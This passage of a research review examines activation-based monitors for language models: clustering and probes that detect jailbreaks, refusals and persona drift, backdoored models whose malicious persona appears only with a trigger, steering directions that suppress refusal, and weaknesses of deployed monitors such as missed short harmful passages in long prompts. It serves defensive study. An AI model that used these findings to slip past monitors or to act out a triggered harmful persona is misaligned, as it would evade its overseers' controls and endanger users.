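Each pattern combines profiles over prompts, token positions and activation coordinates. The 20 values aᵣ(n), one per pattern, summarise prompt n. These summaries are computed without labels, but a classifier trained on labelled prompts is used to identify which ones indicate a jailbreak. A t-SNE plot of the summaries shows clear groups of jailbreak and benign prompts, and the classifier's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were consistently high across the models. Separation was already reliable in early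 layers. The paper's figures of 78% of jailbreaks blocked and 94% of benign prompts preserved come from a separate experiment that skips layers, so they don't measure detection.

The labels indicate whether a prompt comes from a collection of jailbreaks, regardless of how the model replies. The eight models include three base models and a Llama model whose safety behaviour was disabled. These four have little or no refusal behaviour for a jailbreak to overcome, so the signal they share with the tuned models is more likely to reflect the prompt's format than a switch from refusing to answering. Most of the jailbreaks use role-play or tell the model to ignore its rules, and such prompts are often long. Length alone might help the classifier, since the array has a dimension for token position.

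*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found that a fine-tuned BERT model could also distinguish jailbreaks from other prompts from their text alone. Terms referring to company policy and to the developers' goals for the model were among the most informative. When the researchers withheld a type of jailbreak from training, performance on that type fell in some cases, depending on how closely it resembled the other types.

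Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the effect of format on probes for harmful requests. They trained probes on last-layer activations of harmful and ordinary prompts, then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. A request about making a bomb, for instance, became one about making bread. They also reworded the harmless versions to remove the original structure. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and harmful requests from one benchmark, the probe's accuracy was:

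| Test prompts | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | harmful | 99.5% |
| Harmless content, same structure | harmless | 20.6% |
| Harmless content, reworded | harmless | 96.0% |

The probe misclassified about four in five harmless requests as harmful when they kept the original structure. This experiment used plain harmful requests and labelled probes, but clustering could produce the same error with jailbreaks, which usually have a more distinctive format. A simple check would be to put harmless requests into the attack's wording.

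### Predicting whether an attack succeeds

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, labelled prompts by outcome instead of type. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. (35 × 300 is 10,500, so the total may include the 300 plain requests.) An automatic grader marked each reply as a success or failure. They then trained probes on equal numbers of successes and failures to predict the outcome from the last token of the prompt.

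Kirch and colleagues first tested the probes on the attack methods used in training. They then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. The ranges cover the average accuracies of one linear and two nonlinear types of probe.

| Model | Attack methods in training | Methods left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-it | at least 70% | 47–61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | over 80% | 55–62% |
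| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | over 80% | 55–64% |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | over 80% | 74–79% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | at least 70% | 41–51% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks rely on different features and that no simple feature is common to all of them. They add that a universal feature might still exist in a form their probes can't detect.

The probes' accuracy on familiar attacks could come from recognising the wording. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of attempts with two attacks, one of which succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. A probe that only identifies the attack can predict the outcome with 90% accuracy, even if it cannot distinguish successes from failures within either attack. Success rates varied widely in the study, where the median method succeeded 4% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the best 40%. A probe that relied on identifying the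 attack would also fail on a new method, as most of the probes did. Comparing the probes' accuracy on each familiar attack with the accuracy of always guessing that attack's more common outcome would show how much they detect beyond the type of attack.

The results for new attacks may, however, understate how well the activations separate successful attempts from failed ones. The held-out sets appear to include all 300 attempts with a method, and in several models most of those attempts failed. A probe that scores every attempt with an unfamiliar attack too high will have low accuracy, even if it ranks the successes above the failures; AUROC would measure that ranking.

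These findings don't necessarily conflict with the shared component. Ball and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts with plain requests, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. An attack might move all its prompts along the shared direction, while other features determine which ones succeed. A dictionary could then have several regions for jailbreaks, perhaps one per attack. It would place familiar attacks in these regions, but it would assign a new attack to the nearest region, which might contain ordinary requests.

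Any test based on attack success also depends on who or what judges the replies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that keyword matching counted 96.0% of attacks in low-resource languages as successful, while a language model with a stricter rubric counted 2.7%. Automatic scoring gave one attack on Qwen a success rate of about 85%, but when Ball and colleagues read the replies, they found that the model often just repeated the question. A cluster of these "successes" would contain replies without a refusal, many of them with nothing harmful in them.

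### Answers and refusals under the same attack

The most direct comparison of refusals and jailbroken answers is in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu's small study of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Xu added the same kind of attack string to 800 harmful requests. The model refused 752 and gave an unsafe answer to 47. Both groups contained harmful requests with attack strings, so the main remaining difference was the model's reply.

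Xu averaged the activations of the first eight reply tokens and used labelled training examples to define regions for refusals, unsafe answers and ordinary answers. A reply's distance to a region was its average distance to the five nearest examples there. At layer 9, where the groups were furthest apart relative to their spread, a score based on these distances separated unsafe answers from refusals with an AUROC of 0.960. Judging by the reported accuracy and F1 score, the detector caught 13 of the 14 unsafe answers in the test set but also flagged 27 of the 226 refusals.

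The unsafe answers did not form a compact group. Refusals were an average distance of 1.3 from other refusals, but unsafe answers were about 3.0 from other unsafe answers and 2.9 from refusals. Sample size may partly explain this, because the region for unsafe answers had only 33 training examples, compared with 526 for refusals, and the five nearest examples are usually further away when there are fewer to choose from. Even so, a clustering method without labels could easily miss a group this small and scattered.

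Xu's detector also reads activations after the reply has begun. By the eighth token, the words often show whether the model is refusing, so a classifier that reads only the text might do as well. Xu tried using the prompt alone but abandoned this approach, partly because it risked confusing the prompt's format with the model's response.

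## Can clusters show that a model has changed persona?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether clusters formed without labels can detect a change of persona, although Rumbelow proposed using them for this. The nearest attempt may be *Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (2025), which reports five persona clusters across 47 sessions with a model, but it clusters three emotional scores, apparently not activations. Most other evidence uses directions that researchers built from traits or roles chosen in advance. These directions can show what information about persona the activations contain, but they are only indirect evidence of whether clustering would find it.

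A persona is harder to find than a refusal, which usually shows in the opening words of one reply, because a persona lasts for many turns on different topics. A model explaining how to boil an egg uses many of the same words whether it is playing a pirate or a helpful assistant, so the persona may change each activation only slightly. A model can also adopt a persona partially, for example by using a pirate's vocabulary while still describing itself as an AI.

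Averaging activations over a reply makes a weak but steady influence easier to see. Suppose a persona shifts every token's activation by 1 unit along some direction, while other influences vary along it with a standard deviation of 5. The shift is hard to detect at any single token. Over 100 tokens, the standard deviation of the average is 5/√100 = 0.5, half the size of the shift. But this assumes that the other influences are independent from token to token. A topic that runs through the whole reply is not, so it does not average out.

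### Switches, drift and stray turns

In terms of clusters, a persona switch is a lasting move from one region to another. Persona drift is gradual movement, which *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes as movement away from the personality that the model's provider specified. Suppose region A contains mostly ordinary assistant replies and region P mostly replies in the voice of a pirate. Each reply in these invented conversations goes to the region with the nearer centroid:

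| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray turn | A | A | A | P | A | A | A | A |
| Switch | A | A | A | P | P | P | P | P |
| Drift | A | A | A | A | A | P | P | P |
| Drift: position between A (0) and P (1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

At turn 4, the stray turn and the switch look the same, and we can distinguish them only by looking at later turns. If we look only at which region each turn falls in, the drifting conversation seems to switch suddenly at turn 6, but the positions show that the change began much earlier. Detecting drift therefore requires the distances to the centroids as well as the cluster assignments.

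Requiring several turns in a row reduces false alarms. If 5% of ordinary replies fell in region P at random, a 15-turn conversation would have a 54% chance of containing at least one, but less than a 0.2% chance of containing three in a row. In practice, stray replies probably come in runs, because users stay on a topic. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that the meaning of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply's activations were, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and less on its previous position. Three replies in a row in region P might therefore reflect three questions about pirates rather than a change of persona.

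Asking the same question at different points in a conversation would separate a lasting change from an effect of the topic. *ContextEcho* (2026) does this in long coding sessions, asking 25 probe questions at each of 12 points. Across 23 models, average drift ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points on a scale of 0 to 3, so some models changed noticeably and others hardly at all. The scores come from the text of the replies, but a researcher could also record activations for the same questions and check whether they move to different regions.

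### Do replies in the same persona lie close together?

Clustering by distance can separate personas only if activations from the same persona tend to be neighbours. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, using 30 invented characters who differ in formality, expertise, emotion and field. Three chat models played every character in four conversations on each of five topics, with 15 replies per conversation. Sun and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token before each reply and tried to identify the character from it.

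A linear probe learned to do this from labelled examples. The alternative looked up the ten labelled activations with the highest cosine similarity and let them vote. Sun and colleagues also repeated the vote after reducing the activations to ten directions, taken either from the probe or from PCA. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the characters:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
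|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Neighbours, ten directions from the probe | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Neighbours, ten directions from PCA | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

All three models contain information about the character, but ordinary distances between activations miss much of it. Labels can be used to find directions that make the characters easier to separate, whereas using the directions of greatest variance makes the result slightly worse. Centring the activations changed the neighbour scores by less than 0.005, and Euclidean distance gave similar scores. Sun and colleagues did not run k-means or leader clustering, but both rely on the same distances and would probably mix many of the characters together.

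Part of the gap between the probe and the neighbours comes from the scoring. At most ten of the 30 characters can receive votes from ten neighbours, so at least 20 tie at zero, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. This cannot explain the improvement with the probe's directions, because the number of neighbours stayed the same. Averages over whole replies might also form better persona groups than activations from a single token.

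The labels record the character that the prompt assigned, regardless of how well the model played it. Since the last token can draw on the whole conversation, a probe may partly detect the character's description. In two of the models, the characters also became harder to tell apart in later turns, which a detector of lasting switches depends on. With a fixed set of ten labelled directions, the AUROC fell from 0.942 at the first turn to 0.871 at the fifteenth in Llama, and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral. It stayed at about 0.643 in Qwen.

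#### Which layers, and which personas?

Personas look much easier to separate in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025). The study used written statements for 14 personas, covering five personality traits, five ethical theories and four political views. Each persona had 300 matching statements and 300 non-matching ones. For extraversion, a matching statement described someone lively and adventurous, and a non-matching one described someone quiet. Cintas and colleagues ran the statements through three 32-layer instruction-tuned models, applied PCA to the last-token activations, and compared the two groups.

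The groups were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. In Llama 3, the silhouette scores for the personality traits were between 0.79 and 0.81 at the last layer. But they were already between 0.50 and 0.64 at layer 1, where the model has done little processing, so some of the separation probably comes from wording. The distance between the groups' centres grew far more, from about 0.4 to over 27, but this measure also rises when activation vectors get longer from layer to layer.

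To see which personas overlap, Cintas and colleagues searched the last layer of Llama 3 for the coordinates whose values best distinguished the statements matching each persona. The five ethical theories shared 17.6% of all coordinates, and at most 1.4% were specific to any one theory. The four political views shared 9.4%, with 2.1% to 5.5% specific to each. The personality traits shared 7.6%. Clusters might therefore separate a conservative persona from a liberal one more easily than a utilitarian from a moral nihilist.

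These results provide little evidence about whether clustering would detect a change of persona in conversation. The groups came from labels, and each comparison contained only statements for and against one persona, so the difference between the two probably dominated the variance. The models were also reading opinions rather than speaking in character. If a user pasted in a political speech and asked for a summary, the assistant might produce similar activations without changing persona.

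#### Personas as additions to the assistant

A persona may also be difficult to cluster because it keeps much of the default assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features in Gemma-3-4B-IT when the model answered normally, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog), or wrote a story. They selected the features by comparing these labelled settings.

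Of the 108 features selected at layer 9, 24 were common to the assistant and all four characters. At layer 22, only 9 of 196 were, so the speakers became more distinct in later layers. One shared feature, which made the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every speaker. If a character adds little to these shared features, clustering may group its activations with the assistant's.

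Danilov and colleagues linked two features at layer 9 to what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model speaks as a character rather than describing one. The feature with the stronger effect was active in 4% of ordinary assistant samples, at least 97% of samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog, and 45% of samples for the English teacher. The teacher's style was the closest to the assistant's, which suggests that a persona resembling the default would be the easiest to miss.

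The assistant sometimes entered this mode without being asked to play a character. When users expressed stress in one of the ways tested, the feature was active in 23% of samples, and some replies contained stage directions or theatrical language. In multi-turn conversations, Gemma entered the mode immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B moved into it gradually. A method for detecting persona changes would therefore have to recognise both sudden and gradual ones.

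### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues made the most extensive map of personas, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and consultant, and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A language model judged whether each reply took on the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the fully role-playing replies, and separately over those of the partly role-playing replies.

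They then applied PCA to these averages. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components were enough to explain 70% of the variance. The first component had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, and it ordered the roles in nearly the same way in all three models. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end. PCA found this dimension without using the names of the roles, but the averages came from replies designed to vary in persona.

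These directions explained 19% to 34% of the variance in activations from ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Clusters computed from the full activations would mainly reflect the remaining variance.

To measure how far a model is from its default persona, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis:

axis = average for the default assistant − average for all roles played fully

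A reply's position is its average activation projected onto this axis, with higher values closer to the assistant. An axis is useful for tracking drift because it gives a position at every turn, so it can measure shifts too small to cross a cluster boundary. But very different characters can have the same position. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, though playing a demon led to more harmful replies.

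#### What moves a model along the axis?

Lu and colleagues tested three target models by having three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations per subject for each pairing of user and target model. All three target models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

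Lu and colleagues also ran k-means on the user messages and compared the groups with the positions of the replies. Practical instructions, technical questions and requests for editing kept models near the assistant. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular authorial voice, and pressure on the model to reflect on its own nature moved them away. These clusters group message embeddings from a separate model, not the chat model's activations.

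Some changes reversed without any intervention on the activations. In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as an information broker involved in insider trading, and its position moved far from the assistant. The position returned to the normal range after the user made several requests for practical explanations. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated attempts, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. A sequence of regions for this conversation would show the model moving away for several turns and then returning.

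A reply's distance from the assistant is also related to whether the next reply is harmful. Lu and colleagues asked models to play a role in the first turn and asked them a harmful question in the second. The first reply's position correlated moderately with the rate of harmful second replies, with an absolute correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful replies very rarely followed first replies that were close to the assistant, while first replies further away were followed by both harmful and harmless ones.

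#### Activation capping

To keep a model near its default persona, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. If h is an activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum, activation capping replaces h with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

The method changes an activation only if it is too far from the assistant, meaning that its position on the axis is below a set minimum. It moves the activation up to that minimum and leaves its other components unchanged. With a minimum of 3, an activation at position 1 moves up by 2 units, while one at position 5 stays where it is. Lu and colleagues applied the method at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions in the replies used for mapping, which was close to the assistant's average.

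On 1,100 prompts that paired a harmful question with a harmful persona, capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Lu and colleagues used the same evaluations to choose which layers to cap and what minimum to set. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave success rates of about 26% to 35%. Without a jailbreak, the same kinds of question produced harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time.

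A cluster could be used in a similar way if a model had a clear region for its default persona. But capping needs a direction to move the activation along, and moving it towards a region's centroid could also change the topic. The experiment supports monitoring and limiting a labelled persona direction, but it doesn't show that an unlabelled region would work as well.

### Personas that appear only with a trigger

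For a trait chosen in advance, such as flattery, researchers often use a persona vector, which is the difference between a model's average activations when it is prompted to show the trait and when it is prompted to avoid it. Chen and others introduced this method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Lu and colleagues report that persona vectors can detect character changes caused by fine-tuning and steer a model towards or away from a trait.

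A fine-tuned model may show a new persona only when a particular word or phrase, called a trigger, appears. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) created such models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each persona, they used 500 examples that paired a trigger with a malicious reply and 500 that had no trigger and a benign reply. The triggers included "persona: evil" and other short phrases or rare words.

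Without the trigger, the models behaved normally and refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests. When Su and colleagues combined the trigger with a prompt that suited the evil persona, Llama gave usable harmful instructions in 89% of cases and Qwen in 95%. In Qwen, they also measured the activations of replies along the persona vector for evil. The values stayed near the baseline until the trigger appeared, then rose sharply. Higher values accompanied stronger expression of the trait.

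The rise doesn't show whether an observer could have detected the persona before the model began to express it. Su and colleagues averaged activations over the reply, so a malicious reply could raise the value through its content alone. Their comparisons of successful and failed attacks have the same limitation, because the harmful answers are mostly in the successful group. They describe the evidence as correlational. Measuring activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins, would be a stricter test.

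An auditor looking for a hidden persona wouldn't know which trait to choose, but if the internal signal really stays at its baseline without the trigger, clusters built from text that lacks the trigger would have no region for the persona. The auditor would need to include the trigger by luck or try many possible triggers. Rumbelow's Taboo models were an easier case because they hinted at their secret words in ordinary conversation.

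### Persona and refusal

Changing a model's persona can also change whether it refuses. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, a paper accepted for a workshop, computed a direction from prompts that told the model to be compliant and prompts that told it not to be. They added this direction at layer 20 while the models answered 313 harmful requests, and sorted the outputs into refusals, replies that bypassed refusal, and degenerate text:

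| Model | Condition | Refusal | Bypass | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Unchanged | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Compliant direction added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Unchanged | 69.0% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Compliant direction added | 31.9% | 30.0% | 38.0% |

Llama's refusals almost disappeared, but more than half of its outputs became incoherent or otherwise degenerate. It is also unclear how much harmful help Llama gave, since one automatic judge classified 42% of its outputs as unsafe while another gave a success score of only 7%. The experiment shows that the compliant direction can suppress refusal, but not that the model became a willing assistant to criminals.

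The compliant direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so adding it did more than subtract refusal. Zhong and Li argue that the model still computes that it should refuse, but that the persona prevents it from refusing in later layers. As evidence, they report that removing the compliant component in Llama restored refusals to 96.8% at layer 20 and 85.9% at layer 22, but left them at 1.9% at layer 18. Removing a random direction at layer 22 had no effect.

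The results for layers 18 and 20 are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhong and Li added the direction at layer 20, so removing it there undoes the intervention almost immediately, and removing it at layer 18 has no effect because it has not yet been added. The recovery at layer 22 is more informative, because two layers have already processed the altered activation. Adding the refusal direction at layer 22 also brought refusals back to 42.8%, compared with only 2.6% at layer 14. This fits their account, though they note that adding it at layer 14 may cause a separate failure.

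Other work gives mixed evidence on how much refusal normally depends on persona. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing a persona direction from OLMo-3, an open model, changed only one of 100 decisions about requests, while removing random directions changed none. This is compatible with Zhong and Li's result, since adding a large component can change behaviour that the component doesn't normally control. The two studies also used different persona directions.

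How a researcher defines the persona can reverse its apparent relation to refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) measured the direction that a role-play jailbreak adds to an activation. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with −0.18 for Zhong and Li's compliant direction. In Falcon-Mamba, which is not a transformer, the cosine was −0.30. Strengthening refusal in Falcon-Mamba reduced the success rate of role-play attacks to 38.0%, and combining this with removing the persona direction reduced it to 17.5%. Removing only the persona direction left it at 79.5%.

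A developer who watches only refusal could therefore miss a change of persona. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rumbelow's regions are best separated at layer 17, but Zhong and Li intervened at layer 20. Their intervention cannot affect activations at layer 17 at the last token of the prompt, so the prompts would stay in the same regions while the refusal rate fell from 97% to 2%. A persona that comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning could also alter earlier layers, so the regions might change in more realistic cases.

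The refusal rate can also miss improvements. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant, harmful replies became much less common, but refusals rose only slightly and only in some models. The models mostly gave harmless answers instead. Adding the Assistant Axis to a refusal monitor would help detect some persona changes, but perhaps not the compliant persona, whose direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the axis in Zhong and Li's two models.

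## How would a cluster monitor work while the model runs?

A cluster monitor would compare each new activation with a finished dictionary. It could raise an alarm when the activation falls in a region linked to a behaviour, or when it is unlike anything in the dictionary. Rumbelow has only proposed this use, so the procedure below combines Rumbelow's dictionaries with techniques that developers use for supervised probes. For each token, the monitor would:

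1. Take the activation a from the layer that the dictionary covers.
2. Centre it and scale it to length 1, as during construction.
3. Compute its cosine distance to every exemplar.
4. Turn the distances into a score, such as the share of harmful prompts in the nearest region.
5. Combine the score with those of earlier tokens or turns.
6. Compare the result with a threshold. If it is too high, log the request, send it to a slower check or stop the reply.

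The model computes the activation at the last token of the prompt before it chooses the first word of its reply, so a monitor that reads this activation could stop a reply before it begins. A monitor for refusal might need only this one activation per request. A monitor for jailbreaks or persona changes would also need activations from the reply, because some exchanges become recognisable only once the model starts answering.

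### What to read from the distances

The nearest region is the simplest readout, but it doesn't record how close the vector was to falling in another region. In the earlier example with exemplars at 0 and 50 degrees, a vector at 24 degrees belongs to region A and one at 26 degrees to region B. If the model refuses most prompts in A and few in B, this two-degree change turns a high refusal score into a low one, although the distances to the exemplars hardly change. Averaging the scores of several nearby regions makes such jumps smaller. Keeping all the distances preserves the most information, but someone then has to decide how to weight thousands of numbers.

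Rumbelow used SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, to measure how much information is lost when each activation is reduced to its nearest region. In one test, classifiers predicted labels such as sentiment or news topic from the share of a text's tokens in each region, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 203 regions, the classifiers reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for classifiers using averages of the raw activations. With 20,295 regions, they reached about 87%, which is 90.5% of the raw-activation accuracy.

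The first version of the paper reported 93.0% for the dictionary with 203 regions. Its formula kept both which region was nearest and how similar the activation was to it. If this explains the higher score, a monitor could recover much of the lost information by storing one extra number per token. Other details of the test may also have changed between the versions.

A classifier trained on all the distances would be a supervised probe built on an unlabelled dictionary. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tested the equivalent for SAEs and found that probes on SAE features outperformed probes on raw activations when run-time computation was limited. An unlabelled dictionary can therefore help a monitor trained on labelled data, although Rumbelow's region numbers did worse than raw activations on SAEBench.

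### From tokens to requests

A request may contain a dozen tokens or several hundred thousand, and the monitor has to reduce their scores to one decision. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on labelled prompts, using activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The probes discussed below were trained without very long prompts, but some test prompts surrounded a harmful request with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

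| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average missed nearly every long attack because the harmful part was so small. If 100 of 900,000 tokens are harmful, they contribute only one part in 9,000 to the average. A moving average m responds to short passages instead. With s as the score of the current token, the monitor computes

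m(now) = ½ s + ½ m(previous)

Suppose s is 1 for suspicious tokens and 0 for other tokens. One suspicious token raises m from 0 to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor would therefore respond to three suspicious tokens in a row but not to a single one.

Using the highest value makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, which have more chances to produce a false peak. If ordinary text crossed the threshold once in 100,000 tokens, a request of 1,000 tokens would have a 1% chance of a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens would almost certainly cause one. The probe with ten-token windows gave the best compromise in the table, but it also passed each activation through a small neural network, so the windows may not account for all of the improvement.

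Kramár and colleagues also got good results on long prompts by training on them, but this made training 22 times as expensive. How a monitor combines tokens matters for clusters too. The share of tokens in each region, which Rumbelow used on SAEBench, is an average over the whole text, so a monitor that used it could miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt, as the plain average did.

Long exchanges also make it harder to label regions. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same greeting, and a researcher gives every token the label of its exchange, the region for greetings will look half harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, faced this problem when they trained a probe at Anthropic to detect questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens and gave the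 most weight in training to places where it was most confident of harm. The probe could then treat the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless without a large penalty. A simple equivalent for clusters would be to ignore every region whose harm rate is close to the base rate.

### Thresholds and escalation

The developer should set the threshold on traffic that was not used to build the dictionary or label its regions. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation prompts. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. A one-percentage-point rise in false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as a ten-point rise in missed attacks. Cunningham and colleagues instead fixed the false-alarm rate first. For most of their comparisons,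 they set each detector to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

A monitor with two thresholds can let requests with low scores through, flag those with high scores, and send the uncertain ones in between to a language model for a check that takes more compute. Kramár and colleagues found that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked 8% of prompts, gave a lower error than using either alone, although these estimates were highly uncertain.

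Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. It was a shadow deployment, meaning that the system ran alongside the existing one without controlling the replies. A linear probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from a smaller Claude model. The final score weighted the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single classifier on every exchange.

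Other developers also use activation monitors. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. In August 2026, OpenAI described a multistage monitoring system that starts with activation classifiers. Its *Path to Astra*, published in September, mentions adding activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

Anthropic and Google trained their probes on labelled examples. Their results show that reading activations is practical in a large service, but not that unlabelled clusters would detect the same requests. The cluster experiments also provide no detection or false-alarm rates for live traffic.

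### How many alarms would be right?

Successful jailbreaks are rare in ordinary traffic, so a monitor's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones. If a million requests include 1,000 successful jailbreaks, a monitor that detects 95% of them and flags 1% of the other requests will raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

| | Jailbroken | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
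| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are for actual jailbreaks. Stopping the reply at every alarm would cut off replies to more than ten harmless requests for each jailbreak. Sending the alarms to a second check is more reasonable, because that check would process only about 1% of the traffic. If it flags 95% of the jailbreaks and 1% of the false alarms, about 902 jailbreaks and 100 other requests remain, and 90% of the final alarms are correct.

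This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A harmless question about toxic chemicals could easily mislead both, and the second check would then remove fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Clusters might not add as much to a probe, because both would read the same activations.

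False alarms would probably also be more common on some topics than others. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A cluster monitor could have more trouble with such requests, since clustering tends to group activations by topic. If requests from attackers and defenders fall in the same region, the monitor can't distinguish them by the region's number.

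The 0.05% flag rate in the Anthropic trial includes correct flags, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and 95% detection, the monitor in the example would raise about 500 false alarms, and roughly two thirds of all its alarms would be correct.

Showing that a cluster monitor meets this standard would take more ordinary prompts than the refusal experiments contain. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent prompts, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Rumbelow's larger set has 1,176 ordinary instructions. If a monitor raised no false alarms on that many new instructions, its true rate could still be as high as 0.26%, five times the flag rate in the Anthropic trial. Ruling out a rate above 0.05% would take about 6,000 ordinary prompts with no false alarms.

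### The cost of comparing exemplars

The model has already computed the activations, so the monitor only needs to compare them with the exemplars. Each comparison multiplies the numbers in an activation by the corresponding numbers in an exemplar and sums the results. With 5,129 exemplars of 2,304 numbers each, this takes 5,129 × 2,304 ≈ 11.8 million multiply-adds per token. Gemma-2-2B itself uses roughly 2.6 billion per token, about one for each of its parameters.

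| Monitor for one layer of Gemma-2-2B | Multiply-adds per token | Share of the model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2,304 | 0.0001% |
| 203 exemplars | 0.47 million | 0.02% |
| 5,129 exemplars | 11.8 million | 0.5% |
| 20,295 exemplars | 46.8 million | 1.8% |

A separate language model needs far more computation than a cluster monitor. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, counting each multiply-add as two. By the same count, comparing an activation with 5,129 exemplars of 4,096 numbers each would take 42 million operations, about 190 times fewer. A probe that reads 4,096 numbers from each of a model's 46 layers would need only 377,000.

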